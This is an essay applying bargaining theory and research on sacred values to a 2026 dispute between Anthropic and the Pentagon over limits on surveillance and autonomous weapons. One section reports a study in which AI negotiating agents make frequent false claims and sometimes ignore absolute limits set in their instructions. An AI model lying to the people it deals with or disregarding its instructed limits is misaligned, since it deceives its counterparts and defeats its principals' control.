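Organisations can also commit themselves to a position by sending an agent with instructions the agent cannot change, by stirring up public opinion until any concession would look like surrender, or by pointing to other negotiations in which a concession would count against them. Schelling also noticed that it is easier to commit to a principle than to a number. A union that demands $2.07½ an hour will have trouble explaining why it could not accept $2.02¼, but it can stand firm on wages that keep up with the cost of living.

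Whatever their motives, Anthropic and the Pentagon both took positions that would be hard to abandon. Each publicly announced a principle, "no mass domestic surveillance" for Anthropic and "any lawful use" for the Pentagon. Hegseth's memo covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one. Amodei's staff and customers would have noticed if he gave way. Schelling suggested that parties who fear a stalemate may prefer to negotiate in secret, and the two sides seem to have been more flexible in their private drafts than in their public statements. He also warned that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is deliberately making it hard to back down, or doing so by instinct or by accident.

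The tactic is dangerous when both parties use it. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each of whom signs a binding offer before the other's letter arrives. They commit themselves to incompatible terms and make no sale, although many prices would have suited both.

Threats raise the same problem, because carrying one out often hurts the person who made it. Schelling argued that a threat is therefore credible only if that person has a reason to carry it out anyway. A threat also fails against someone who is already committed, and then it "can only make certain the mutually disastrous consequences". Anthropic had insisted on its two bans for months before Hegseth threatened it. If officials believed Anthropic was committed, they could not have expected the threat to change its mind, though it might still have served as a warning to other suppliers. If they thought Anthropic was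 bluffing, the threat was a reasonable test, but failing to carry it out would have damaged their credibility. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to punish a critic, which would be a simpler motive and would mean that carrying out the threat was no sacrifice.

#### What happens when commitments may fail

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in 1982. In it, two parties make demands, and if the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to stand firm or back down. Each knows how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford found that the parties may fail to agree. More surprisingly, he found that some risk of failure is unavoidable when backing down is unlikely to bring a large loss, which is when commitments are weakest.

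In a simplified example, a deal for restricted use gives the developer and the state 60 to share, and they would normally take 30 each. Each can try to commit to getting 50, and an attempt succeeds one time in ten. If only one of them succeeds, it gets 50 and the other gets 10. If both succeed, they make no deal.

| | Other party does not try | Other party tries |
|---|---|---|
| A party that does not try expects | 30 | 28 |
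| A party that tries expects | 32 | 29.7 |

Each party does better by trying, whatever the other does. So both try, each expects slightly less than 30, and one negotiation in a hundred breaks down. If attempts succeeded nine times out of ten, a party that expected the other to try would do better not to try, because two attempts would usually destroy the deal.

The outcome also depends on how much each side asks the other to give up. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models parties who face a penalty for backing down that grows with the amount they concede. If neither backs down, they make new demands in the next round, and both lose by waiting. Suppose they have 100 units to share, and a developer that has demanded 60 loses three units for every unit it concedes. If the state also demands 60, the developer can back down and accept 40, but the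 penalty for conceding 20 is 60. That leaves it with −20, so it would rather have no deal. If the state demands only 45, the developer can concede 5 and accept 55, which leaves it with 40 after a penalty of 15. The more moderate demand is therefore more likely to get a concession.

In Dutta's model, the parties always agree in the end, and a party generally gets a larger share if it would lose more by backing down. If they know each other well enough to abandon plans that would hurt them both, they agree at once. These results require that the parties can divide what they are bargaining over however they like. If Anthropic's last two restrictions and the Pentagon's refusal of them were both absolute, neither side could reduce its demand.

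### A reputation for obstinacy

A flexible party can also gain by acting inflexible. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied bargaining in which each party might be a type that never changes its demand. They call such types irrational, although a person with a protected value would behave the same way. Flexible parties have a reason to imitate these types, because an opponent who believes the imitation will give in. Levin (2006), in notes with the same title, compares the result to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to quit.

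Suppose a state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer will never sell full use. It also thinks that a flexible developer would give in half the time in each round of talks. The state should raise its estimate to 18 per cent after one refusal, 31 per cent after two and 64 per cent after four. At some point it will do better to accept restricted use than to keep waiting. A flexible developer that can hold out for four rounds therefore gets the same terms as one that would have held out for ever.

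Abreu and Gul found that this kind of bargaining leads to delay, which wastes part of the gain. The delay disappears as the chance of meeting an inflexible type falls to zero, and the more patient party then gets the larger share. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants did imitate the inflexible types built into the game, though some made more accommodating opening demands.

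The theory fits the months of talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon fairly well, because each side had reason to wonder whether the other would eventually give in. Hegseth's deadline then forced Anthropic to reveal whether it would, but it also left the Pentagon less time to learn from further refusals. If both sides really were inflexible, more time would not have helped, since two inflexible parties in Abreu and Gul's model never agree unless their demands are compatible.

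### Whether a forbidden use is indivisible

Political scientists have had a similar argument about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both better off. His two main answers were that states may have reasons to misrepresent private information, such as how strong they are, and that they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. He also considered a third explanation, that some issues cannot be divided, but thought it rare. Most disputes involve several issues, so a state that gives way on one can ask for money or a concession on another.

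Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Imagine two states that both want a holy city worth 100, which neither will share. One has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the city's value. On average, fighting gives them 48 and 32. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, they would expect 60 and 40, so both prefer the draw to war even though the city cannot be divided. In Powell's view, the real obstacle is that they cannot commit to accepting the result, because the state that loses the draw may decide to fight after all.

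Powell's argument assumes that both states value a chance of getting what they want. A developer with a strictly lexicographic preference would reject any chance of losing, so its red line rules out a lottery over full use as well as a sale. Drawing lots therefore cannot solve a conflict between two protected values, even if everyone could be trusted to accept the result.

Fearon's doubts about indivisible issues are more relevant to the dispute over Claude, which involved several matters. Anthropic and the Pentagon could bargain over the definition of mass surveillance, which agencies could use the model and which data they could analyse. Anthropic's reported offer to the National Security Agency was an attempt to divide the issue this way. Trust was also a problem, as Powell would expect, because Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts to check whether the Pentagon kept a promise.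 But Powell was writing about states that have no authority above them, while courts can enforce a contract between a company and a government. An enforceable promise might have solved the trust problem, provided the Pentagon was willing to give one.

### How AI agents handle a negotiation with no possible deal

Zhu and colleagues gave AI models a case much like the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A buyer wants a site and insists on complete freedom over how to use it. The seller will sell only if the buyer preserves the site's current use, and no sum of money can change that. The right outcome is for them to recognise the impasse and walk away. But because the most the buyer would pay is higher than the least the seller would take, a careless negotiator might think they only have to agree on a price.

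The researchers used the case to screen 232 models for a larger tournament. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself in six runs of up to six rounds of messages. Only 149 models, or 64 per cent, walked away every time. When a model fails to walk away, Zhu and colleagues say, it often keeps haggling over the price or hides the conflict behind vague wording that would not pass a legal review.

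The test measures whether a model recognises and obeys an absolute limit in its instructions, which is different from having a protected value of its own. A model failed if it lapsed in even one of six runs, so the result does not mean that 36 per cent of negotiations ended in a bad deal. The researchers did not give this case to people, who might make the same mistake. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better.

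The models that went on to the tournament often made false claims, especially when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 0.23 lies per message in negotiations over several issues and 0.50 in negotiations over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent negotiating only over price relies on claims its opponent cannot check, such as what a job costs or what someone else has offered. In negotiations over several issues, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with getting about three percentage points more of the shared gain. This correlation is small and does not show that lying caused the better results.

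## Why money and threats can harden a refusal

In experiments on real political disputes, people who held a protected value grew angrier about a proposed deal when researchers added money to it, while people with only a strong preference grew less angry. These results suggest a backfire effect, in which adding a material offer or a threat to a deal increases opposition to it. The bargaining models leave this effect out. In them, an extra payment never makes a deal worse for the party that receives it, and at worst it changes nothing because that party has ruled the deal out at any price. A government that mistook a developer's protected value for a strong preference could harden the developer's refusal by improving its offer.

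### Peace deals in Israel and the Palestinian territories

In the best-known test, *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with a direct stake in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

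All the participants opposed the compromises. The researchers classed as "moral absolutists" those who rejected a trade no matter how much it would benefit their people. Among the settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about giving up any part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 per cent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes. About 80 per cent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

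Each group took part in two experiments, and each experiment had three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, a third of the settlers read about a treaty that would create a Palestinian state and require Israel to give up 99 per cent of the West Bank but not to take in any refugees. Another third read the same treaty with an added promise that "the United States would give Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years". For the remaining settlers, the treaty instead added that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. That concession had little practical value, because the treaty already said that Israel would take in no refugees, but the Palestinians held the right sacred.

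The other experiments followed the same plan.

| Participants | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, but take in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
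| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
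| Refugees | Give up the right of return | US and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and settle refugees only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. It increased both among absolutists, including absolutist refugees.

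The source of the money does not seem to explain the result. The students might have objected to taking an enemy's money, since Israel was the payer in both of their experiments. But the settlers reacted just as badly to money from an ally. A promise of peace also backfired, though peace is hard to call a bribe. Some participants may not have believed the promise, and a promise that sounds false can itself be infuriating.

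Everyone opposed the compromises from the start, and the money made them more hostile. The experiments therefore show how a refusal can harden, but they are weaker evidence on whether a better offer can lose a deal that was otherwise achievable.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Ginges and colleagues measured this partly in odds, the number of people who react a certain way divided by the number who do not. A concession by Israel roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust (a factor of 0.518) and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack (0.519). A concession by the Palestinians cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers to a quarter (0.25). If 20 settlers in 100 had intensely supported violence without the concession, about 6 in 100 would have done so with it.

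The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so a belief that it would work better probably doesn't fully explain their responses. The evidence was weakest for the settlers' average support for violence, where the difference could more easily have arisen by chance.

Ginges and colleagues argued that modest changes in public anger can matter a great deal to leaders. In the 2006 Palestinian election, Hamas beat its rival Fatah by only 44 to 41 per cent of the vote but won 57 per cent of the seats. This suggests one way individual psychology could affect an organisation. Its leaders may refuse a deal because it would outrage the people they answer to.

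### Offers and sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme

The experiments in Israel and the Palestinian territories tested offers but not threats. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports an online survey of Iranians that tested both. In the survey, 1,418 people answered questions about nuclear energy. Their average age was 30, 83 per cent were men, about three-quarters had a university degree and just over half lived in Iran. Asked how they felt about Iran stopping its nuclear energy programme, 193 of them (14 per cent) said it should not do so however great the benefits.

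Each participant then read one version of a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes and hand their facilities to the United Nations. One version contained only these terms, another added $40 billion in economic funds for Iran, and a third added a warning that the United Nations would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they would approve of the deal and how angry Iranians would be if their government accepted it.

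Reactions to the money and the sanctions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined the two groups and compared them with those who read the plain deal. Among participants with a protected value, adding money or a threat lowered approval and raised the anger they expected. Among the rest, it affected neither. Forty billion dollars did not win over even the participants without a protected value, so the offer would have been a poor one even if it had not backfired.

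The result for anger was fairly strong (p = 0.013). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no effect. The result for approval was weaker, because its p-value of 0.041 came from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which checks both directions, would have given about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

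Combining the groups also limits what the study can show about disputes in which one side relies on threats. The researchers described their study as the first to show a backfire effect for disincentives, but they reported no separate comparison between the sanctions version and the plain deal. With roughly 60 people holding a protected value in each group, the survey could easily have been too small to detect a real difference between the effects of money and threats.

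In a second experiment, 579 Iranians answered the same questions, this time about nuclear weapons. Seventy-five said that Iran should not give up its weapons programme however great the benefits, but neither money nor threats changed those participants' approval or expected anger. Participants also linked nuclear energy more closely than weapons with national respect and religious duty. Dehghani and colleagues concluded that a protected value can have different effects on different issues.

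The data do not establish that conclusion, though it may be right. The difference between the energy and weapons results was borderline significant for anger (p = 0.067) and far from significant for approval (p = 0.55). Only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the value, so the experiment might have missed a real effect.

People who treated the energy programme as a protected value tended to be closer to the regime, and those who lived in Iran thought that sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them more than the Revolutionary Guard. Dehghani and colleagues also noted that Iran had expanded its nuclear work as sanctions grew. This link could easily have another explanation, such as governments imposing sanctions because the programme was growing. In 2015 Iran's government accepted limits on the programme in return for relief from sanctions, though it did not give up nuclear energy,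 so a state can evidently make a bargain that some of its citizens would find outrageous.

### Moral outrage and moral cleansing

The usual explanation for why a larger offer can cause more anger comes from Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), who argued in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that people must not weigh some commitments against other things. Someone who calculates what her friendship is worth in money has already failed as a friend, however high the figure. Anyone who proposes a taboo trade-off is inviting her to make that calculation.

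On this theory, people protect themselves in two ways. One is moral outrage, in which they harshly judge the character of anyone who considers the trade, feel anger or contempt towards that person, and want to punish both the offender and those who let the offender off. The other is moral cleansing, in which people who feel tainted by merely having thought about the trade do something to reaffirm the value it threatened.

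In one experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from political organisations to judge ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and forbidden ones, such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the forbidden purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarian students hardly minded the forbidden purchases, so the outrage depended on what a person's community considered for sale.

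The students also said how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before seeing the list of forbidden purchases and half afterwards. Those who answered afterwards were more willing on average, at 5.68 compared with 4.35 among liberals and 5.46 compared with 4.48 among conservatives. Tetlock and colleagues interpreted this as moral cleansing, but acknowledged a simpler possible explanation, that the list alerted students to a political threat worth opposing.

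In the other experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director. In half of the versions, the director could spend $1 million either on saving a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Outrage was 5.14 when he quickly chose equipment and salaries, and 5.71 when he chose them after long thought. Even when he saved the boy, outrage was much higher if he had thought for a long time (3.43) than if he had decided at once (1.51). The other versions described a tragic trade-off, in which the director had one liver and two dying boys, and participants thought better of him if he took his time.

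These results give a leader a reason to reject a taboo trade-off quickly and in public, because followers may hold it against her if she considers the offer at all. They also suggest why a large offer might be worse than a small one, since a token payment is easy to ignore but a large one makes it plain that she is being asked to put a price on the value.

The experiments do not show this directly, however. Tetlock and colleagues asked participants to judge other people's trades. They did not offer participants money to give up their own values, and they did not test threats. People threatened with sanctions must also weigh a value against a material loss, so they might be outraged for the same reason. But a threat could stiffen a refusal even if no protected value is involved. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a 2026 handbook chapter, describes the theory of reactance, which the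 psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. According to the chapter, people who believe they are free to do something are often motivated to restore that freedom when someone threatens it, even if they did not particularly want to use it. A teenager may insist on going to a dull party because her parents have forbidden it.

### What happens when something is at stake

People lose nothing by getting angry at an imaginary treaty, and studies closer to a real decision have more mixed results. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, with and without compensation. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), offering money cut acceptance from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent in a survey of 305 people and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another of 206. The amount offered made no difference.

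This effect is larger than those in the peace-deal experiments, since the money made many willing people unwilling. But many of the Swiss would have accepted the waste site for nothing, apparently as a civic duty, so they were not protecting a value that ruled it out. Money seems to have undermined that sense of duty. Residents might also have inferred from the payment that the site was dangerous. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a review of fifty experiments, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes list the information an incentive conveys as one of four ways it can weaken people's willingness to help others. They found such weakening common and the opposite rarer. In many cases, though, the incentive still helped, only less than it would have if people were purely selfish.

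*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevada residents in which the offer of an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition to a repository. This result is easily confused with a backfire, but the offer did not increase opposition. Residents' answers depended more on the danger to future generations and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely.

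In some experiments, people have given up actual money. Ryan (2014), in *No Compromise*, offered Americans up to $4 if a political group they disagreed with also received a donation. People who opposed cuts to Social Security, the national pension scheme, could take the full $4 only if the conservative Tea Party Patriots got $5. About 65 per cent refused every offer, including smaller sums tied to smaller donations. People who favoured cuts faced the same choice with a progressive group, and 44 per cent refused every offer.

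Refusal was somewhat more common among people who saw the issue as a matter of right and wrong. The link was borderline, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.08 depending on what else Ryan took into account, and having an extreme opinion predicted refusal more strongly. Someone might also turn down $4 simply because she would rather keep $5 out of her opponents' hands, so the choice shows that people will give up money to avoid helping the other side, but not that the money offends them.

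*Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2020) reports three experiments in which people bargained over political policies with real money at stake. Those with stronger moral convictions about an issue bargained more aggressively, which supports the broader idea that moralised issues are harder to settle. The experiments did not test the backfire effect, which would require comparing the same offer with and without an added payment.

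### How far to trust the backfire effect

The peace-deal experiments remain the strongest evidence for the effect. The researchers assigned the deals at random, so the added benefit very probably caused the difference in anger among absolutists. The samples were large and consisted of people who would have had to live with such a treaty. The tests of added benefits were one-tailed, but doubling their p-values would not change the conclusion.

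The contrast between absolutists and everyone else is weaker evidence, because nobody can assign people at random to hold a protected value. Those who hold one may also be more religious, more nationalistic or more distrustful of foreigners, and one of these traits could explain why they reacted badly to the offers. In Iran, they were both more religious and more nationalistic. Dehghani and colleagues checked whether people thought the deal was meant to mislead Iranians, and found that this suspicion did not explain the effect.

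Few people have tested the effect independently. Scott Atran, Jeremy Ginges and Douglas Medin all helped write the peace-deal study, the large Iranian survey and the small survey that preceded it. *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) reports that small survey, which asked 75 Iranians about a deal with and without $40 billion from the European Union. Only eight of them held a protected value. The researchers defended the result by arguing, correctly, that an effect has to be large to show up in so small a group. But a significant result from a small group is also more likely to be a fluke or to greatly exaggerate the effect.

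The team partly replicated its own result in a larger survey in 2010, which again found more anger. The same researchers have also studied Islamic law in Indonesia and a disputed religious site in India. Other researchers ran the Swiss, Nevadan and American studies, but none of those studies sorted participants with the absolutist test and then added money to the same deal. A replication by an unconnected team, in which participants had something to lose, would do more to settle the question than further surveys of the same kind.

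Offering a person money to give up a protected value may harden their refusal, and there is enough evidence to treat this as a real risk. There is less evidence that threats do the same, and no experiment has tested either effect on companies or ministries.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic mainly through threats. In late February 2026 it gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that if Anthropic refused, it would lose its $200 million contract or, worse, be designated a supply-chain risk. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic hand over an unrestricted version of Claude.

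Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and went ahead with the designation, but it later dropped the threat to use the Act. Hegseth went further, writing on social media that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". According to S&P Global, a government lawyer conceded in March that the post had no legal effect.

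If the ultimatum had backfired, Anthropic should have become harder to deal with, for example by withdrawing earlier offers, adding new conditions or leaving the talks. Before the ultimatum, it had given up all but two of its restrictions and accepted the use of Claude for missile defence, according to a spokesperson in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*.

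The day before the deadline, Anthropic was still insisting on the same two restrictions. "Regardless, these threats do not change our position," Amodei wrote. He said the company strongly preferred to keep serving the Department, and he kept its other proposed terms on offer for as long as the military needed them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also said it was not walking away from the talks. The company complained that the Pentagon's latest wording had made almost no progress, but it asked for nothing new.

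Anthropic kept talking even after the government carried out its main threat. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed negotiations with Under Secretary Emil Michael by 5 March. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought the two sides had been "within inches" of a deal. Michael sent his "very close" email on 4 March, five days after Hegseth announced the designation.

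That email could even suggest that the threat had worked, but it does not show which side had changed its position. Hegseth's team was reportedly ready to drop some of its qualifying phrases on the last morning before the deadline. At most, the record shows that Anthropic kept refusing two uses while still wanting a contract. Testing the threat's effect would require comparing Anthropic with an identical company that had received no threat, and no such company exists.

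The ultimatum did provoke people outside the negotiations. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to follow Anthropic's lead, and more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist for similar limits on its Gemini models, as Nolan reported. The open letter's signatories accused officials of playing the companies off against each other. These were individuals reacting to a threat against a value that many of them shared, so the psychological research applies to them more directly than to Anthropic. But people who sign open letters are not a random sample, and they may have held the same views before the threat.

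### Other reasons for Anthropic to refuse

Anthropic could have refused under pressure without feeling outrage. The contract was worth less than one per cent of the company's revenue, so losing it was a weak threat. Amodei said Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If his figure is right, the company had accepted a loss larger than the contract's value when nobody was threatening it.

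The designation was much more serious, but Anthropic had reasons to doubt the threats or to expect to survive them. No American company had ever received the label, and experts disagreed about whether the Defense Production Act could be used this way. A threat that looks legally doubtful gives a company a reason to wait for the courts.

A leader with no protected value of his own might also refuse in order to keep the loyalty of employees who have one. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Amodei's position had won support from his employees and could help the company recruit idealistic engineers as it prepared for a stock-market listing. Tetlock and colleagues' results suggest that such employees would have condemned him for appearing to consider selling the two restrictions.

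Giving in might also have gained Anthropic very little. Steven Feldstein, who studies the military use of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". A person familiar with the military's work with AI companies said the administration and Republicans wanted to get rid of Anthropic "once and for all". If Amodei believed that, he could have expected another demand soon after conceding the first, which would make conceding a bad bargain whatever his values.

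Anthropic was not generally hostile to the administration. It had recently added a former official from President Trump's first term to its board, spent $3.1 million on lobbying over the previous year and explored an investment from a fund in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. But it also opposed the administration on state AI laws and on chip exports to China. This record makes it seem more likely that Anthropic had decided which few points it would not concede than that it had been provoked into hardening its position.

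The simplest explanation for Anthropic's refusal may be the wording of the Pentagon's last offer. Anthropic said the new text, "framed as compromise", came with legal language that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. If so, the company turned down terms that still did not give it what it had asked for, and the threats may have had little to do with its decision.

### Signs of hardening at the Pentagon

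Outrage is more visible on the government's side. After Amodei refused, Michael publicly called him a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. Tetlock and colleagues define moral outrage as a combination of harsh judgements of character, open anger and support for punishment. Because Michael is one person, we can at least ask whether he felt it. He may equally have been trying to weaken Amodei's public standing hours before a deadline.

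The Pentagon also became less willing to negotiate once Anthropic put pressure on it. On 4 March, Michael described the two sides as very close. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, he said he saw little chance of resuming talks. He called the lawsuit an "expected reaction" that would not change the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026).

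This is the clearest change of position in the record, and it followed a threat to the Pentagon's authority to choose its own terms. But a government department has an ordinary reason to stop negotiating when someone sues it. If the Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic in mid-March, its lawyers would have struggled to argue that the company endangered national security.

Officials also had practical reasons to stand firm. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Claude and saw the risk of losing access to it. A customer that discovers such a dependence may insist on full control or look for another supplier, even if it holds no protected value.

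Still, the Pentagon had a lot to lose by refusing. Axios reported that some federal officials privately wanted to keep Claude for warfighting and cyber defence, and that they credited Anthropic with much of an American lead over China, which they estimated at six to twelve months. The military was also using Claude extensively in the war with Iran. Hegseth nevertheless insisted on "all lawful uses". He was willing to give up a tool that his own side valued, which is some evidence that the principle mattered to him for its own sake, although he could also have expected the loss to last only until a rival's model was ready.

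## Symbolic concessions

In the peace-deal experiments, the people who became angrier when offered money became less angry when the other side offered a symbolic concession, a gesture of little practical value that requires the giver to compromise on its own protected value. Such a gesture might have helped the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon more than a larger contract or a harsher threat. Both sides made offers, but some had practical value, others required the giver to give up almost nothing, and at least one offended the side it was meant to satisfy.

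### What makes a concession symbolic

Suppose two brothers quarrel over the farm their father left them. Each believes he was the one who kept it going and won't say otherwise. Then one of them tells the family that his brother did most of the work in the bad years. No land changes hands, but he has given up a claim that mattered to him. If he had only promised to obey their father's will, he would have given up nothing, because the will binds him anyway.

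Like the brother's admission, the concessions that Ginges and colleagues tested had one side give up a claim it held sacred without changing the practical terms of the treaty. They did not test a gesture that required no sacrifice, so their results cannot show that the sacrifice was what calmed people. Kind words might have worked as well. The sacrifice probably matters, though, because giving up a cherished claim is stronger evidence of sincerity than kind words, which anyone can offer.

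Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, suggest another reason. People who would be outraged by an offer of money can sometimes put one sacred value ahead of another, such as their religion ahead of their family. If both sides give up something sacred, the exchange looks less like a sale and more like a tragic trade-off. One of their examples is the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who wrote that Egyptians had been used to treating Israel as "taboo". His visit to Israel's parliament in Jerusalem did not itself move any border, but it broke a taboo that Egypt had kept for decades.

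A gesture can also fail because it looks self-serving. After the 2005 earthquake in Kashmir, villagers told Atran and Axelrod that American helicopters and aid signs were an attempt to buy their support. The villagers praised Cuban doctors, who had come and gone without publicity.

### What Israeli and Palestinian leaders said

The experiments tested members of the public, who do not negotiate treaties. In February 2007, Atran, Axelrod and Davis put similar trade-offs to leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories, and reported the results in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (2007). They checked the published statements with 14 of the interviewees.

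The leaders mostly reacted as the public had. They refused a compromise offered on its own, and refused more emphatically when money was added. But while members of the public with a protected value had been inclined to say "perhaps" once the other side made a symbolic concession, the leaders wanted that concession before serious talks could start, and then wanted material terms too.

Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return for Palestinian refugees. When interviewers added American aid to rebuild Palestinian infrastructure, he answered, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology from Israel would be important, "but only as a beginning", because something had to be done about the houses and land Palestinians had lost.

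Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was asked about a Palestinian state along the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, provided the Palestinians showed that they meant it and changed their textbooks, which is partly a matter of recognition. He also required a material concession, border adjustments that would put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

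The order of symbolic and material concessions seems to matter. Israel was desperately short of money when it was founded in 1948, but it would not consider compensation from Germany for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly declared its contrition. Without that declaration, the payments would have looked like a price for the dead.

Other remarks made with an apology can also spoil it. A former Iranian diplomat told the researchers that US secretary of state Madeleine Albright had seemed to apologise to Iran in 2000 for past offences. Albright then added that unelected people still controlled its army, courts and police. Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup.

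In May 2007 the researchers also suggested that each side give up a false statement that the other found hateful. Hamas would renounce an article of its covenant based on an antisemitic forgery, and Israel would renounce the slogan "A land without people for a people without land". Leaders on both sides accepted that this could be a psychological breakthrough, but fighting in Gaza ended the discussion.

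These interviews are weaker evidence than the experiments because they had no comparison group, the leaders did not have to keep any promise they made, and politicians have good reason to ask for more whatever they privately think. But the interviews are closer to the dispute over Claude, because the people interviewed were bargaining for an organisation or a state. If Anthropic and the Pentagon were similar to these leaders, a gesture could have opened the way to an agreement without settling the contract's terms.

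### Anger and sadness at the negotiating table

The emotion a negotiator shows when making a demand can also matter. Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Interpersonal Effects of Expressed Anger and Sorrow in Morally Charged Negotiation*, found that when people attached moral significance to what they were negotiating over, they conceded more to an opponent who showed sadness than to one who showed anger. In other negotiations a show of anger can win concessions, so ordinary bargaining advice may not suit moral disputes.

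Under Secretary Emil Michael publicly showed his anger when he called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". If the finding about anger carries over to this dispute, the insult was a poor way to get Amodei to concede, though Michael may have been addressing officials, voters or other suppliers. Judge Lin found that the private negotiations stayed respectful, so anger is unlikely to explain why months of emails failed to produce a contract.

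### The offers and counter-offers

*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) describes a court filing that made many of those emails public on 30 June 2026. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) transcribes a podcast interview in which Michael gives his own account. He says the contracts he inherited contained 25 pages of restrictions, including bans on using AI to manage a battlefield or defend against a missile attack. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions.

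Michael recalls asking Anthropic about two hypothetical attacks. In the first, a swarm of drones attacks a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and the military wants AI to pick out the decoys and aim a laser. He says Anthropic thought it could work on that. In the second, a Chinese hypersonic missile leaves two minutes to respond, and he says the answer was "call me". He acknowledges that Anthropic later denied this. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the missile question to early December 2025 and reports that Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

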